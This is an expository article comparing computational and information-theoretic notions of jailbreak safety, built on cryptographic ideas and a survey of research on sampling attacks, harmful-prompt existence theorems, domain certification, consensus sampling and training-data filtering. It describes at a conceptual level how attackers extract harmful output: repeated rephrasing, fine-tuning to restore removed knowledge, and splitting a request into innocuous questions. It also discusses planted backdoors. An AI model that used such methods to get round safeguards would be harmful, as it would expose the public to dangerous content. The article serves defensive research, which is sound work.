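# Computational hardness of jailbreaking as a substitute for impossible harmful outputs

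## Two meanings of "safe": no harmful input exists, or none can be found

Computational hardness of jailbreaking is the idea that an AI model can count as safe against misuse even if some inputs would make it produce harmful output, as long as finding those inputs would take more computation than any attacker has. A stricter standard requires that no such inputs exist. Cryptographers have worked with both kinds of claim since the 1940s, and nearly all everyday encryption, such as in web traffic or bank payments, meets only the weaker one. Whether the weaker claim would also be enough for AI models depends a good deal on exactly what each claim means, and most of the terms for defining them come from cryptography.

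### How a language model answers, and what surrounds it

A language model is a program that takes a prompt as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its weights, a long list of numbers learned from a very large body of text, determine how it computes these probabilities. To produce an answer, software picks one token using a rule called the decoding strategy, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same answer each time. Sampling picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, and a setting called the temperature controls how often it picks less probable ones.

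With sampling, a prompt has a distribution of possible answers, so the useful question is how probable a harmful one is. Standard models give every token some probability, so any answer, including a harmful one, has some chance of being generated unless the decoding strategy cuts off improbable tokens. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested 313 undisguised harmful requests on five fairly small open-weight models whose developers had trained them to refuse. With one greedy answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful output for 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer for 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. A single refusal is therefore fairly weak evidence about the other answers a model might give to the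 same prompt.

A safeguard is any measure against misuse. Refusal training works inside the model. After the initial training, developers train the model further to refuse harmful requests. The other safeguards work outside the model. An input classifier, usually a smaller model, checks the prompt and can block it. An output classifier checks the answer, sometimes while the model is still generating it, and can cut it short. Staff or software also monitor the traffic of whole accounts and may spot a pattern that no single exchange would show, and the provider can then ban the account. Only a provider that runs the model on its own machines has all of these safeguards. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can leave out everything except the refusal training.

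A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce output its safeguards are meant to prevent. Some jailbreaks work for only one request. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as chemistry or computer intrusion, so the person who finds it can reuse it and share it. This difference matters for any argument based on how much work it takes to find a jailbreak, because people who are given a universal one don't have to search for it themselves.

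### Secrecy against anyone, and secrecy against anyone with a budget

The one-time pad, an old cipher, is a clear example of security without any assumption about the attacker. The sender and receiver share a key, a string of random bits as long as the message. The sender combines each message bit with the key bit in the same position using XOR, which gives 0 if the two bits agree and 1 if they differ. The receiver recovers the message by applying XOR again with the same key. For example, the message 10 and the key 01 give the ciphertext 11. An eavesdropper who sees 11 can try all four possible keys, but each key gives a different one of the four possible messages. Since the four keys were equally likely, the eavesdropper knows no more about the message than before, and a faster computer would not help.

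Claude Shannon set out the general theory in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). The pad's property is called perfect secrecy, which means that every possible message is exactly as probable after the interception as it was before. Perfect secrecy requires a key at least as long as the message, and Boaz Barak's textbook chapter *Cryptography* gives a short proof. Suppose the key has n bits and the messages are longer. A given message, say all zeros, can turn into at most 2^n different ciphertexts, one for each key. But under any single key, different messages must give different ciphertexts, or the receiver could not decrypt them, so more than 2^n ciphertexts are possible. Some of these cannot have come from the all-zeros message, and an eavesdropper who sees one of them learns that the message was not all zeros.

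Long keys are a burden in practice as well as in theory. Soviet agencies that used one-time pads struggled to manufacture enough keys and used some of them twice. Analysts in the US Army's Venona project, which began in 1943, discovered the reuse, and the project exposed hundreds of agents over the following decades. This did not contradict the theorem about the pad, which assumes that each key is used only once.

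Modern ciphers give up perfect secrecy. AES-128, a standard cipher, protects terabytes of data with a 128-bit key. By the counting argument it cannot be perfectly secret, and the obvious attack is to try every key until one turns the ciphertext into sensible text. The cipher is secure only because nobody can carry out that attack. The mathematician John Nash described this kind of security in 1955, in letters to the US National Security Agency that Rosulek's *Basing Cryptography on Intractable Computations* quotes at length. Nash pointed out that the ciphertext soon determines a short key in theory, but that this need not matter if computing the key, "although possible in principle", takes long enough. The letters stayed classified until 2012, by which time other people had built the field on the same idea.

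### The vocabulary of bounded attackers

Once security depends on how much computation an attacker can do, the designer needs a way to control how much an attack requires. The security parameter, written λ, is a setting such as key length that increases the attacker's work far faster than the defender's. Each added key bit doubles the number of keys to try but makes encryption only slightly more work. Rosulek estimates the cost of such computations at 2018 cloud-computing prices. A computation of 2^50 processor cycles cost about $3.50, 2^65 cycles cost $130,000, 2^75 cost $130 million, and 2^92 cost about $20 trillion, the yearly output of the United States. Running 2^128 cycles would take a billion times the economic effort of human civilisation to date. Special hardware would lower these costs, but not by enough to make 2^128 cycles affordable.

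Cryptographers usually measure the difficulty of an attack in bits of security. A system has n bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2^n steps. Work factor is an older and more general term for the effort needed to break a system, in any suitable unit. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), a draft guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, rates AES-128 at 128 bits. RSA, a cipher that an attacker can break by factoring a large number, needs a 3,072-bit key for the same rating, because good factoring methods are much faster than trying every key. In 2017, researchers broke the hash function SHA-1 by finding two inputs with the same output. The attack took about 2^63 evaluations, which would have cost between $110,000 and $560,000 in rented computing, so a medium-sized company could afford to break a system with 63 bits of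 security.

A rating of this kind holds against known attacks. Barker and Barker themselves write that advances in attack methods and the prospect of quantum computers have brought the single number into question. For example, RSA-3072 and AES-128 are both rated 128, but a quantum computer could break RSA-3072 with comparatively few resources, while AES-128 would be far harder to break.

Definitions of security limit the attacker's chance of success as well as the attacker's computation. The chance can't be zero, because an attacker can always guess the key once and be right with probability 2^-128, so the definitions ignore success probabilities that are small enough. Formally, a probability f(λ) is negligible if p(λ)·f(λ) goes to zero as λ grows, for every polynomial p. Here p is the number of tries. An attacker who succeeds with probability f on each try succeeds within p tries with probability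 at most p·f, so no polynomial number of tries makes up for a negligible chance. The function 2^-λ is negligible, but 1/λ^5 is not. At λ = 128, 1/λ^5 is about 3 in 100 billion, so an attacker can expect a success in about 34 billion tries, which is a small computation.

Most of these systems need a task that is easy in one direction and hard in the other. *A Course in Theory of Cryptography* (Garg, 2026) introduces the idea with password storage. A website keeps only a scrambled form of each password, called its hash. The site can quickly compute the hash from a password to check a login, but a thief who steals the list of hashes cannot recover the passwords. Such a function is called a one-way function. Anyone can compute f(x) quickly, but every efficient algorithm that receives f(x) for a random x has only a negligible chance of finding an input that gives the same value. The random choice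 of x is essential. People do not choose passwords at random, so a thief who tries common passwords against the list will find many matches.

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, a major open question in computer science. Cryptographers instead rely on hardness assumptions, which are unproved but well-tested beliefs that no efficient algorithm solves a certain problem. They build on such an assumption with a reduction, a proof that anyone who breaks the system could also solve the problem.

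A modified one-time pad shows how a reduction works. Instead of a long random pad, the sender and receiver share a short key k and use G(k) as the pad, where G is a pseudorandom generator, a function whose output is assumed to be indistinguishable from random bits by any efficient program. Suppose a program can tell encryptions of one message from encryptions of another. The same program can then be used to test the generator. Take a string r, which may be truly random or may have come from G, XOR it with one of the two messages, and give the result to the program. If r is truly random, this is a real one-time pad, and the program can do no better than chance. If r came from G, the program does better than chance, and this difference distinguishes G's output from random bits. The test has at least half the advantage that the attack on the cipher had, so anyone who can break the cipher can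 also break the generator. The reduction doesn't prove that the generator is secure, but it makes the cipher's security depend only on the generator, which many people can examine.

### The two definitions for models

Both standards carry over to language models almost word for word. The first is information-theoretic safety:

For every input x, Pr[harmful output | x] ≤ ε.

Here ε is a stated bound, and it does not matter how anyone came by x. The second is computational safety:

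For every attacker with budget t, Pr[the attacker finds a harmful x] ≤ ε(t).

This version of safety allows any number of harmful inputs to exist. It guarantees only that an attacker who puts in effort t has a small chance of finding one, and the function ε(t) describes how that chance grows with effort. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) earlier made the same distinction for classifiers that small changes to an input can fool. It gives a definition in the form of a game and an example that relies on digital signatures. *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (2025) uses the phrase "computational safety" in an unrelated sense, for a framework that treats safety checks, such as the detection of jailbreak prompts, as statistical hypothesis tests.

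In the first definition, ε bounds the chance of harm in a single answer to any input, so how much protection it gives depends on the number of queries. An attacker who can ask n times has a chance of up to n·ε of getting a harmful answer. An ε of 10^-4 is therefore low enough for an ordinary conversation, but not for a persistent attacker who uses a script. To keep the total chance at or below 1% over a billion queries, ε has to be 10^-11 or less.

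Read literally, the second definition fails for any fixed model with even one jailbreak. "All attackers" includes a very short program that has the jailbreak string written into it and prints it. Nobody may know how to write that program today, but it exists, takes almost no computation, and succeeds every time. Cryptographers avoid this problem by having the user draw a random key after the attack method is settled, so that no method can have the answer built in. The probability in the definition is over the choice of key. *Cryptography* summarizes the lesson as "There is no secrecy without randomness." Garg even grants attackers prepared advice for each key length, and the definitions still work because the advice cannot depend on a key that has not been drawn yet.

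For a model, something has to serve as the key. It could be a secret string that the developer draws at random, or perhaps the randomness of the training run, though it is far from clear that two training runs on similar data have different jailbreaks. When people call a model "hard to jailbreak" in practice, they usually rely only on the fact that nobody has found or published a jailbreak so far. That kind of hardness can be real and useful, but it has no probability attached, and a single forum post revealing a jailbreak ends it.

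Neither definition is precise until several other things are specified, including what counts as harmful. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) describes a model as a map from prompts to responses, with a set of unsafe responses that is the same for every prompt, though it allows that the set could depend on the prompt in general. The same deceptive email can be an exercise in a security course or a tool for fraud. In practice, researchers use an automated judge and pick a cut-off. Angell and colleagues used a judge that scores answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and counted 0.75 and above as harmful. A different cut-off would give a different rate of harmful answers for the same set of answers.

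Since almost every prompt has some chance of a harmful answer, "harmful input" needs a threshold too. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) formulates the problem as deciding whether a given prompt, with a given model, decoding strategy and judge, leads to a harmful response with likelihood at least τ. If τ is extremely small, nearly every prompt is a jailbreak and the search is trivial. If τ is one half, a prompt that gives harmful output once in a hundred tries does not count, even though an attacker could succeed by submitting it repeatedly.

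The attacker's access matters at least as much. With black-box access, an attacker can only send prompts and read answers. With white-box access, the attacker has the weights and can compute how each small change to a prompt shifts the model's probabilities, or retrain the model. Many arrangements fall between the two, and the labels do not specify details such as how many accounts the attacker may open, whether the provider explains why it blocked a request, or how soon it bans someone. A claim of computational safety is incomplete without these details, because they affect how hard it is to find a harmful input.

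The value of t also depends on which of the attacker's resources are counted. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, object that the usual measure, the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer within a set number of tries), ignores how much effort the attack takes. In their example, one model complies with a harmful request at once and another on the tenth attempt, yet with a limit of ten tries both score 100%. They instead count the arithmetic operations needed to run the target model, compute gradients if the attacker has the weights, run any second model that proposes new prompts, and run the judge that decides whether an attempt has worked. This count is sensible for a laboratory, but it omits skilled people's time and the accounts that a provider bans along the way, which for some attackers may be most of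 what an attack requires.

Finally, a test covers only the attacks that somebody ran, while the definition covers every attacker within the budget. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* concludes that a defence's success rate against any one attack is only an upper limit on its real strength. Red-teaming, the authorized attempt to break a system's safeguards so that its developers can measure and repair them, can reduce that upper limit but can never establish a lower limit. In cryptography, the lower limit comes from a reduction and a hardness assumption.

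### Three toy models

Three hypothetical models show how much the two definitions can differ. The harmful output is the same dangerous recipe for all three, and each model refuses when a user asks for it directly.

The first model never learned the recipe. Its training data contained neither the text nor anything from which the model could work the recipe out. It might still produce the text by chance, as any sampler might, but if the recipe takes 200 tokens and the vocabulary has 100,000, blind luck has a probability of around 10^-1000. The model satisfies the information-theoretic definition with an ε that nobody need worry about, and an attacker gains nothing from a larger budget, more cleverness or a copy of the weights. (One who already has the recipe can paste it into the prompt and have the model repeat it, but then the model has added nothing.)

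The second model contains the recipe but outputs it only if the prompt includes a particular 128-bit string, which the developer drew at random. This model is as unsafe as possible by the information-theoretic definition, because some input is certain to produce harmful output. But an attacker who does not know the string has a probability of at most t/2^128 of finding it in t guesses. At 10^12 guesses a second, far more than any real service would answer, the attacker would make about 3 × 10^19 guesses in a year. There are 3.4 × 10^38 possible strings, so the chance of success would be about 10^-19.

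That figure depends on black-box access. If the software stores the string in readable form, anyone who steals the software can read it. The developer can instead store only a hash of the string, as websites do with passwords, so that the program can check an input without containing the string. But the weights still contain the recipe, and a thief may be able to extract it without the string. If an employee leaks the string, the model is no longer computationally safe for anyone.

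The third model also contains the recipe and usually refuses to give it, but 1 in 10,000 random rephrasings of the request succeeds. The attacker needs only a supply of rephrasings and a way to recognise success. The chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − 10^-4)^n. The first success takes 10,000 tries on average, which is less than three hours at one try a second.

| Tries | Second model (secret 128-bit string) | Third model (1 in 10,000 rephrasings) |
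|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10^-39 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 3 × 10^-37 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10^-35 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 3 × 10^-34 | 99.995% |
| 3 × 10^19 (a year at 10^12 a second) | 10^-19 | certain |

In cryptographic terms, the second model has 128 bits of security and the third has about 13. Halving the third model's failure rate through better training would add one bit, so matching the second model would take about 115 such halvings. The designer of the second model can add a bit just by making the string one bit longer.

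A tester who sends a few dozen prompts will not see any of this, because all three models refuse every time. Only the third is known to resemble real models. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports getting harmful output from open-weight models of intermediate size on most of 400 test prompts, within about 10,000 attempts per prompt, and the repeated sampling by Angell and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Those results are for undefended models that anyone can query without limit. A provider with classifiers and account bans may well stop an attacker long before 10,000 attempts, and the difficulty then comes more from the bans than from the rarity of successful rephrasings.

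### Harm by accident

Everything so far concerns people who are looking for harmful output. Most users are not, and some of them get it anyway: wrong advice about a medicine, say, or a dangerous instruction in answer to a clumsy but innocent question. The rate of harmful output on ordinary traffic is a third quantity. If D is the distribution of the prompts that ordinary users send, the rate is

r = Pr[harmful output], with x drawn from D.

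Information-theoretic safety also bounds the accident rate r. A bound that holds for every input holds for any mixture of inputs, so r ≤ ε. Computational safety gives no such guarantee. In the second toy model, suppose the secret string happens to match an identifier that one hospital's record system pastes at the top of every prompt. Outsiders who guess at random still succeed with a probability of 10^-19 a year, so the search is as hard as before. But every query at the hospital that touches on the subject can now release the recipe, and the accident rate there rises from about zero to nearly one. The search is hard because attackers don't know the string, which doesn't stop the string from appearing in ordinary prompts.

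Conversely, a model can be easy to attack and still rarely release the recipe by accident. An attacker could get the recipe from the third toy model in an afternoon. But if only one ordinary query in a million asks for the recipe, and 1 in 10,000 of those gets it, then r is 10^-10, or one accidental release in ten billion queries.

The two quantities are related in one way. An attacker who can imitate ordinary users needs about 1/r of their prompts to get the same harm, so a search never has to take more queries than that. This limit is weak at realistic query budgets. Suppose a provider is confident of banning any attacker within 100,000 queries, and r is one in a million. The attacker fails nine times out of ten, which might seem like decent protection, but ordinary users send millions of queries without being banned. Angell and colleagues calculate that a million queries a day, each with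 a 10^-6 probability of harm, produce one harmful output a day on average. Large services answer billions of queries.

Robustness research makes the same distinction. In the main construction of Garg and colleagues, a classifier makes mistakes on a small share α of unmodified inputs, and they prove that attackers with bounded computing power cannot push the error rate above about α. The hardness assumption limits the mistakes attackers can add, but the classifier still makes the original ones.

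Search and accident also draw on different parts of the same statistics. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from a query's elicitation probability, the chance p that one sampled answer to it shows the behaviour in question. For n queries they then define the worst-query risk, which is the largest of the n values of p, and the aggregate risk, which is the chance that at least one of n answers, one to each query, shows the behaviour:

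1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ⋯ (1 − pₙ).

An attacker looks for the query with the highest probability p of producing a harmful output, whereas the risk of an accident accumulates over all queries. With a million queries and p = 10^-6 for each, the worst-query risk is one in a million, so no prompt in the set would count as a jailbreak by any usual threshold. But the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harmful output, is 63%.

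Such rates are also hard to detect in advance. Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day. A test of 1,000 queries has a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing a failure that occurs at a rate of 10^-6. If 1,000 random queries produce no failures, that shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. These limits apply even if the test queries are a perfect sample of the traffic, which they seldom are.

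The last thing to specify is the distribution D, without which r has no value. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, treat this as the central difficulty in estimating rare failures. They use a second language model to define an explicit, reproducible distribution over prompts. On that distribution, they can estimate the probability of severe cases (in their experiments, extreme consumption of computing resources) from as few as 200 evaluations. Their method makes models comparable, but how well the estimate applies to a given service depends on how closely the artificial prompts resemble what its users send, including in their wording. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewrites of the same question, made without adversarial intent, could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

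## How far harmful outputs can be made impossible

Information-theoretic safety requires a low probability of harm on every possible input. Several theorems suggest that certain kinds of models cannot meet this standard, because inputs that produce bad output must exist. None of these theorems establishes how hard such inputs are to find, and each depends on assumptions that a developer can sometimes avoid. Other results give bounds that hold for every prompt, but the methods that achieve them usually make the model somewhat less useful.

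### Proofs that harmful inputs exist

An early theorem of this kind, from Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treats a language model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = α·P₋ + (1 − α)·P₊

Here P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad component before the user has typed anything. Treating the model as a mixture is plausible because training data comes from many sources, some of them unpleasant. A scoring function rates every sentence from −1 to +1 on some behaviour, such as politeness. The theorem also assumes that the bad component's expected score stays at or below some negative number γ whatever the prompt, and that the two components are distinguishable. This second assumption means that each further sentence of text drawn from P₋ is on average more probable under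 P₋ than under P₊, with an average log ratio above β.

Under these assumptions, for any small ε there is a prompt that brings the whole model's expected score below γ + ε. Its length in sentences is

(1/β)·(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4).

The reason is Bayesian updating. A prompt shifts weight towards whichever component makes it more probable. If each sentence favours the bad component, P₋, by a factor of e^β, then n sentences multiply the odds of P₋ by e^(βn), and P₋ outweighs the good component after about log(1/α)/β sentences. From then on the model behaves almost exactly like P₋.

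The prompt length an attacker needs grows very slowly as bad behaviour becomes rarer. From experiments on Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that log(1/α) is between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. At β = 5, training that made the bad component a million times rarer would lengthen the required prompt by less than three sentences. Generating a thousand answers and releasing only the best-scoring one would add about 1.4 sentences. A fixed opening text that steers the model towards good behaviour helps more, since the required length grows in proportion to the length of that text. Wolf and colleagues also conjecture that alignment training may help the attacker in one respect, by raising β and so shortening the required prompt. On the two behaviours they tested, β was about five times larger in the chat model than in the same model before alignment training.

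A short prompt can still take a lot of computation to find. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^300 prompts of 60 tokens, and the formula doesn't identify which one works. The proof constructs its prompt from samples of P₋, which nobody knows how to extract from a real model. Using a stand-in for P₋, Wolf and colleagues got a Llama 2 chat model to lose its alignment on traits such as agreeableness after roughly three sentences, so the search took little computation in that case. Because the experiment tested personality traits, it provides little evidence about dangerous technical knowledge. The theorem doesn't apply if α is exactly zero. It also covers only the model, so it doesn't apply to a provider that can withhold an answer altogether.

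Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, ask a more basic question: can a trained network produce any given output from some input? Mathematicians call a function with this property surjective. The proof is short for the standard building block of a transformer, the network design behind most language models. The block computes

g(x) = f(LN(x)) + x,

where LN, layer normalisation, rescales a vector so that its length stays within a fixed limit, and f is any continuous function. Since LN(x) is bounded, f(LN(x)) can never be larger than some number M. To reach a target output y, one needs an x that satisfies x = y − f(LN(x)). The right-hand side is continuous in x and its length is at most M plus the length of y, so it maps a large enough ball into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous map from a ball to itself leaves at least one point where it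 was, and that point is the x required. A chain of surjective blocks is surjective too, so the result holds for the whole stack, almost regardless of what training did to the weights.

However, this x is a list of real numbers and usually does not correspond to any prompt. A user can enter only tokens, and the model converts each token into one fixed vector, so prompts are scattered points in a continuous space. Jiang and Haghtalab state that their theorems do not directly apply to attacks by prompt. They also prove that surjectivity fails once a model feeds its own output back in, as it does when it generates text. They made GPT-2, an old and small model, output a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article that could not have been in its training data, but they did so by setting the input vectors directly. This method requires access to the weights and a copy of the target text, so an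 attacker could use it to produce a recipe only if they already had the recipe.

The result is more worrying for image generators and robots, whose inputs are continuous anyway. Someone who wants a drone to hit a building may know exactly which trajectory it should fly and lack only the sensor input that would cause it. But Jiang and Haghtalab point out that the existence of such an input doesn't mean anyone can compute it efficiently. They add that worst-case hardness would protect very little, because an attacker needs to succeed only on some targets.

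*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) makes the widest claim, that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every adversarial prompt. Vassilev, who works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, published the paper in a journal in May 2026. The argument adapts Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It represents the safeguards as a checker that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a proof the checker can verify.

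For large n, the checker can never verify a statement of the form "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits", where x is a prompt that the policy forbids. Infinitely many of these statements are true, because there are infinitely many forbidden prompts and only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer. But if the checker could verify one of them, a simple program could go through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and print the first x that passes. Apart from a fixed amount of code, this program contains only the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down (20 bits if n is a million). The program is therefore much shorter than n bits when n is large, yet it prints a prompt that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction.

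The proof therefore establishes that some facts about how far prompts can be compressed cannot be verified. A safeguard does not need to verify such facts, and the policy already forbids the prompts used in the argument. The proof does not show that any prompt evades every safeguard. Taken literally, the conclusion is false, because a system that blocks every prompt has a finite set of rules and no jailbreaks. The same is true of a system that answers only a hundred approved questions with fixed, harmless replies. The version for real models, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length, has another gap because the statement about x is false in one of its two cases, so the checker's failure to verify it proves nothing.

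Perhaps no finite set of rules can stop all harmful prompts while still letting through a wide range of useful ones. This is quite plausible given how ambiguous language is, and would be worth proving, but it does not follow from Gödel's theorem. There are firmer results about filters under cryptographic assumptions.

Vassilev's practical advice doesn't depend on the proof. As NIST summarised it in June 2026, developers should keep red teams searching for new adversarial prompts, update the safeguards whenever they find one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to reach a point where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". This is computational safety in economic terms, but no theorem establishes how difficult finding exploits can be made. Vassilev also notes that the proof doesn't show attackers how to find adversarial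 prompts, which leaves defenders room to make the search harder.

### Bounds that hold for every prompt

The system with a hundred approved questions suggests that developers can prove more about a model if they narrow what it does. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren et al., 2025) develops this idea for systems with one job, such as a chatbot that answers health questions. In its method, a large general model L writes the answers. A much smaller guide model G, trained only on text from the permitted domain, assigns a probability G(y) to each answer y without taking the prompt as input.

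When a prompt x arrives, L proposes an answer y of N tokens. The system releases y only if

log₂ [L(y|x) / G(y)] ≤ k·N,

where k is a threshold that the developer chooses. In other words, L may find the answer more probable than the guide does, but only by a limited factor per token. If the answer fails the test, L proposes another, and after T failures the system declines to answer. For the combined system M it follows that

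M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y) for every prompt x.

Any answer y that passes has L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN)·G(y), and L is sampled at most T times, so the probability of returning y is at most T·2^(kN)·G(y). The attacker controls x, but this bound does not depend on x, so no prompt can raise it.

Suppose k = 3, T = 1, and the guide gives each token of an off-topic answer a probability of 1%. For an answer of ten tokens, the bound is (8 × 0.01)^10, or about 10^-11. If the guide gives each token of an on-topic answer a probability of 20%, then 8 × 0.2 is more than 1, so the bound does not restrict the answer. In three test domains (Shakespeare, computing news and medical questions), Emde and colleagues set k so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic texts. At least 95% of the off-topic texts then had a bound below 10^-10.

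The guarantee is narrower than the definition of information-theoretic safety because it applies to one exact text at a time, while the definition limits the total probability of the vast number of ways to word a dangerous answer. Adding up the bound over all forbidden texts of N tokens gives 2^(kN)·T times the guide's total probability of producing any of them. With k = 3 and N = 100, the factor 2^(kN) is about 10^90, so the sum is informative only if the guide is extremely unlikely to produce forbidden text. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot compute the sum and instead report the largest bound over a finite sample of off-topic texts.

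The guide also captures little of an answer's meaning, because it measures whether the answer resembles text from the domain. "Once a year" is a good reply to a question about tax returns, but a tax chatbot might also give it to someone who asks how often to shower. Emde and colleagues accept that their method probably cannot align a model so that it gives good advice rather than bad. It can keep a tax chatbot from discussing explosives, but it would be much less useful for a chemistry tutor, because a dangerous synthesis and a homework answer may both resemble text from the domain.

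Consensus sampling drops the narrow domain and uses several complete models instead. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, start with k models, of which s are safe, though nobody needs to know which ones. In each round the algorithm picks a model at random, samples an answer y from it, and computes the probability that every one of the k models gives to y. It then releases y with probability

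(average of the s smallest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities).

If no answer passes within R rounds, the algorithm abstains. Suppose an attacker has tampered with one of three models so that it gives some harmful answer a probability of 0.9, while the two safe models each give that answer a probability of 10^-9. When the tampered model proposes the answer, the algorithm releases it with a probability of about 3 × 10^-9. An answer to which all three models give the same probability always passes.

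For every prompt and every set U of unsafe outputs, the guarantee is

Pr[output in U] ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models),

where a model's risk is its own probability of producing something in U. In any one round, the chance of releasing a particular y works out to be the average of the s smallest probabilities, and this cannot exceed the average over the s safest models. Summing over U and over R rounds gives the result. The bound covers all the wordings of a harmful answer together, which domain certification can't do in practice, and it holds without anyone having to write down what counts as harmful.

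How often the algorithm abstains depends on the models' overlap. For two models, this is the sum, over all answers, of the smaller of their two probabilities. It ranges from 0 for models that never give the same answer to 1 for identical models. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is at least 0.2, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9^R. Getting this bound below 1% takes 44 rounds, which also multiplies the bound on risk by 44. If the safe models have an average risk of one in a million, the combined system's risk could be as high as 44 in a million.

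Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap may shrink exponentially with the length of the answer, since two good models seldom write the same essay. The method works better for yes-or-no decisions and short factual answers. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), calls the control of risk partial and proposes a variant that uses the record of failed samples to identify models that are unsafe for a given task.

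The guarantee is weak against jailbreaks for another reason, because it limits risk only to the extent that the models are already safe. If a universal jailbreak gives every model a 50% chance of harmful output, the bound is R/2, which is already 100% at R = 2. Kalai and colleagues expect their method to be more useful against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that someone plants in a model, because an attacker would have to plant the same trigger in more than k − s of the models. Jailbreaks, by contrast, often work on many models that nobody has tampered with.

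### Removing the knowledge

Both methods restrict the output of models that may well contain the harmful material. The alternative is to keep that material out of the training data, which should bring a model close to one that never learned the recipe. The model would then lack the bad component that prompts amplify in Wolf's theorem, at least for that knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on the full data and some on data without documents related to biological threats.

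O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training documents in two stages. A keyword search kept any document with fewer than two terms from a blocklist, which settled more than 90% of the documents with little computation. A small classifier then read the rest and decided which to exclude, using less than 1% of the computation that training the model took. In the stricter version, they left out the classifier and removed every document the keyword search had flagged, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training.

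To measure what remained, they used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice biology questions that experts wrote as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Many of the questions can be guessed from the answers alone (choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, where chance is 25%), so the team also scored each answer without showing the model the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on this harder test.

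The more demanding test was to try to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, further training that anyone with a model's weights can do. Earlier safeguards for open-weight models typically failed within a few hundred training steps. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, which took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles had no effect on the filtered models but quickly undid circuit breaking, an alternative method that trains a finished model to scramble its processing of dangerous topics.

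These results are strong compared with those for other safeguards, but they don't establish a bound. One attack, at a cost within reach of a hobbyist, failed to restore the knowledge, though a longer run on better material might succeed. The tests also used fairly small models that answered single questions. A more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology that the filter leaves in.

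Filtering fails most clearly when the prompt supplies the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further questions and paired each with a passage containing the answer. The filtered models then did well, because they could still read and reason about biology. Adding circuit breaking to the filter prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. How much this matters depends on the uplift, which is how much the model adds to what an attacker could do without it. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the uplift is likely to be limited if the attacker can find the passage with a search engine anyway. That seems right for looking up a fact, but it is less obvious when the attacker has the documents and lacks the skill to apply them.

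### Harmless answers that add up

All the bounds so far apply to one answer at a time, but an attacker can ask many questions. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han et al., 2024) argues that a model can therefore be perfectly robust to jailbreaks and still unsafe. Someone who wants to know how to defraud elderly people could ask about common worries in old age, how banks contact their customers, and what makes a letter persuasive. None of the answers would be a harmful output by any usual definition, so even ε = 0 would not rule out the harm.

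They measure what an attacker learns instead of what the model outputs. Let q be a question whose answer should stay secret, a* its correct answer, and h the record of all the attacker's exchanges with the model. If p(a*|q) is the attacker's confidence in the correct answer beforehand and p(a*|h,q) the confidence afterwards, the impermissible information leakage is

p(a*|h,q) · log [p(a*|h,q) / p(a*|q)].

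The logarithm measures how much the attacker's confidence has grown, and the factor in front gives more weight to increases that leave the attacker nearly sure. Going from 10% to 90% confidence counts as 1.98 with natural logarithms. Going from 0.1% to 0.9% is also a ninefold increase but counts as only 0.02, since the attacker still has little idea of the answer.

One experiment used two small models to try to extract answers to WMDP biology and chemistry questions from a larger model with filters on its inputs and outputs. On biology, sending a few innocuous-looking questions yielded about twice as much information as a standard automated jailbreak and triggered the filters less often. On chemistry, the advantage was statistically clear for only one of the two small models.

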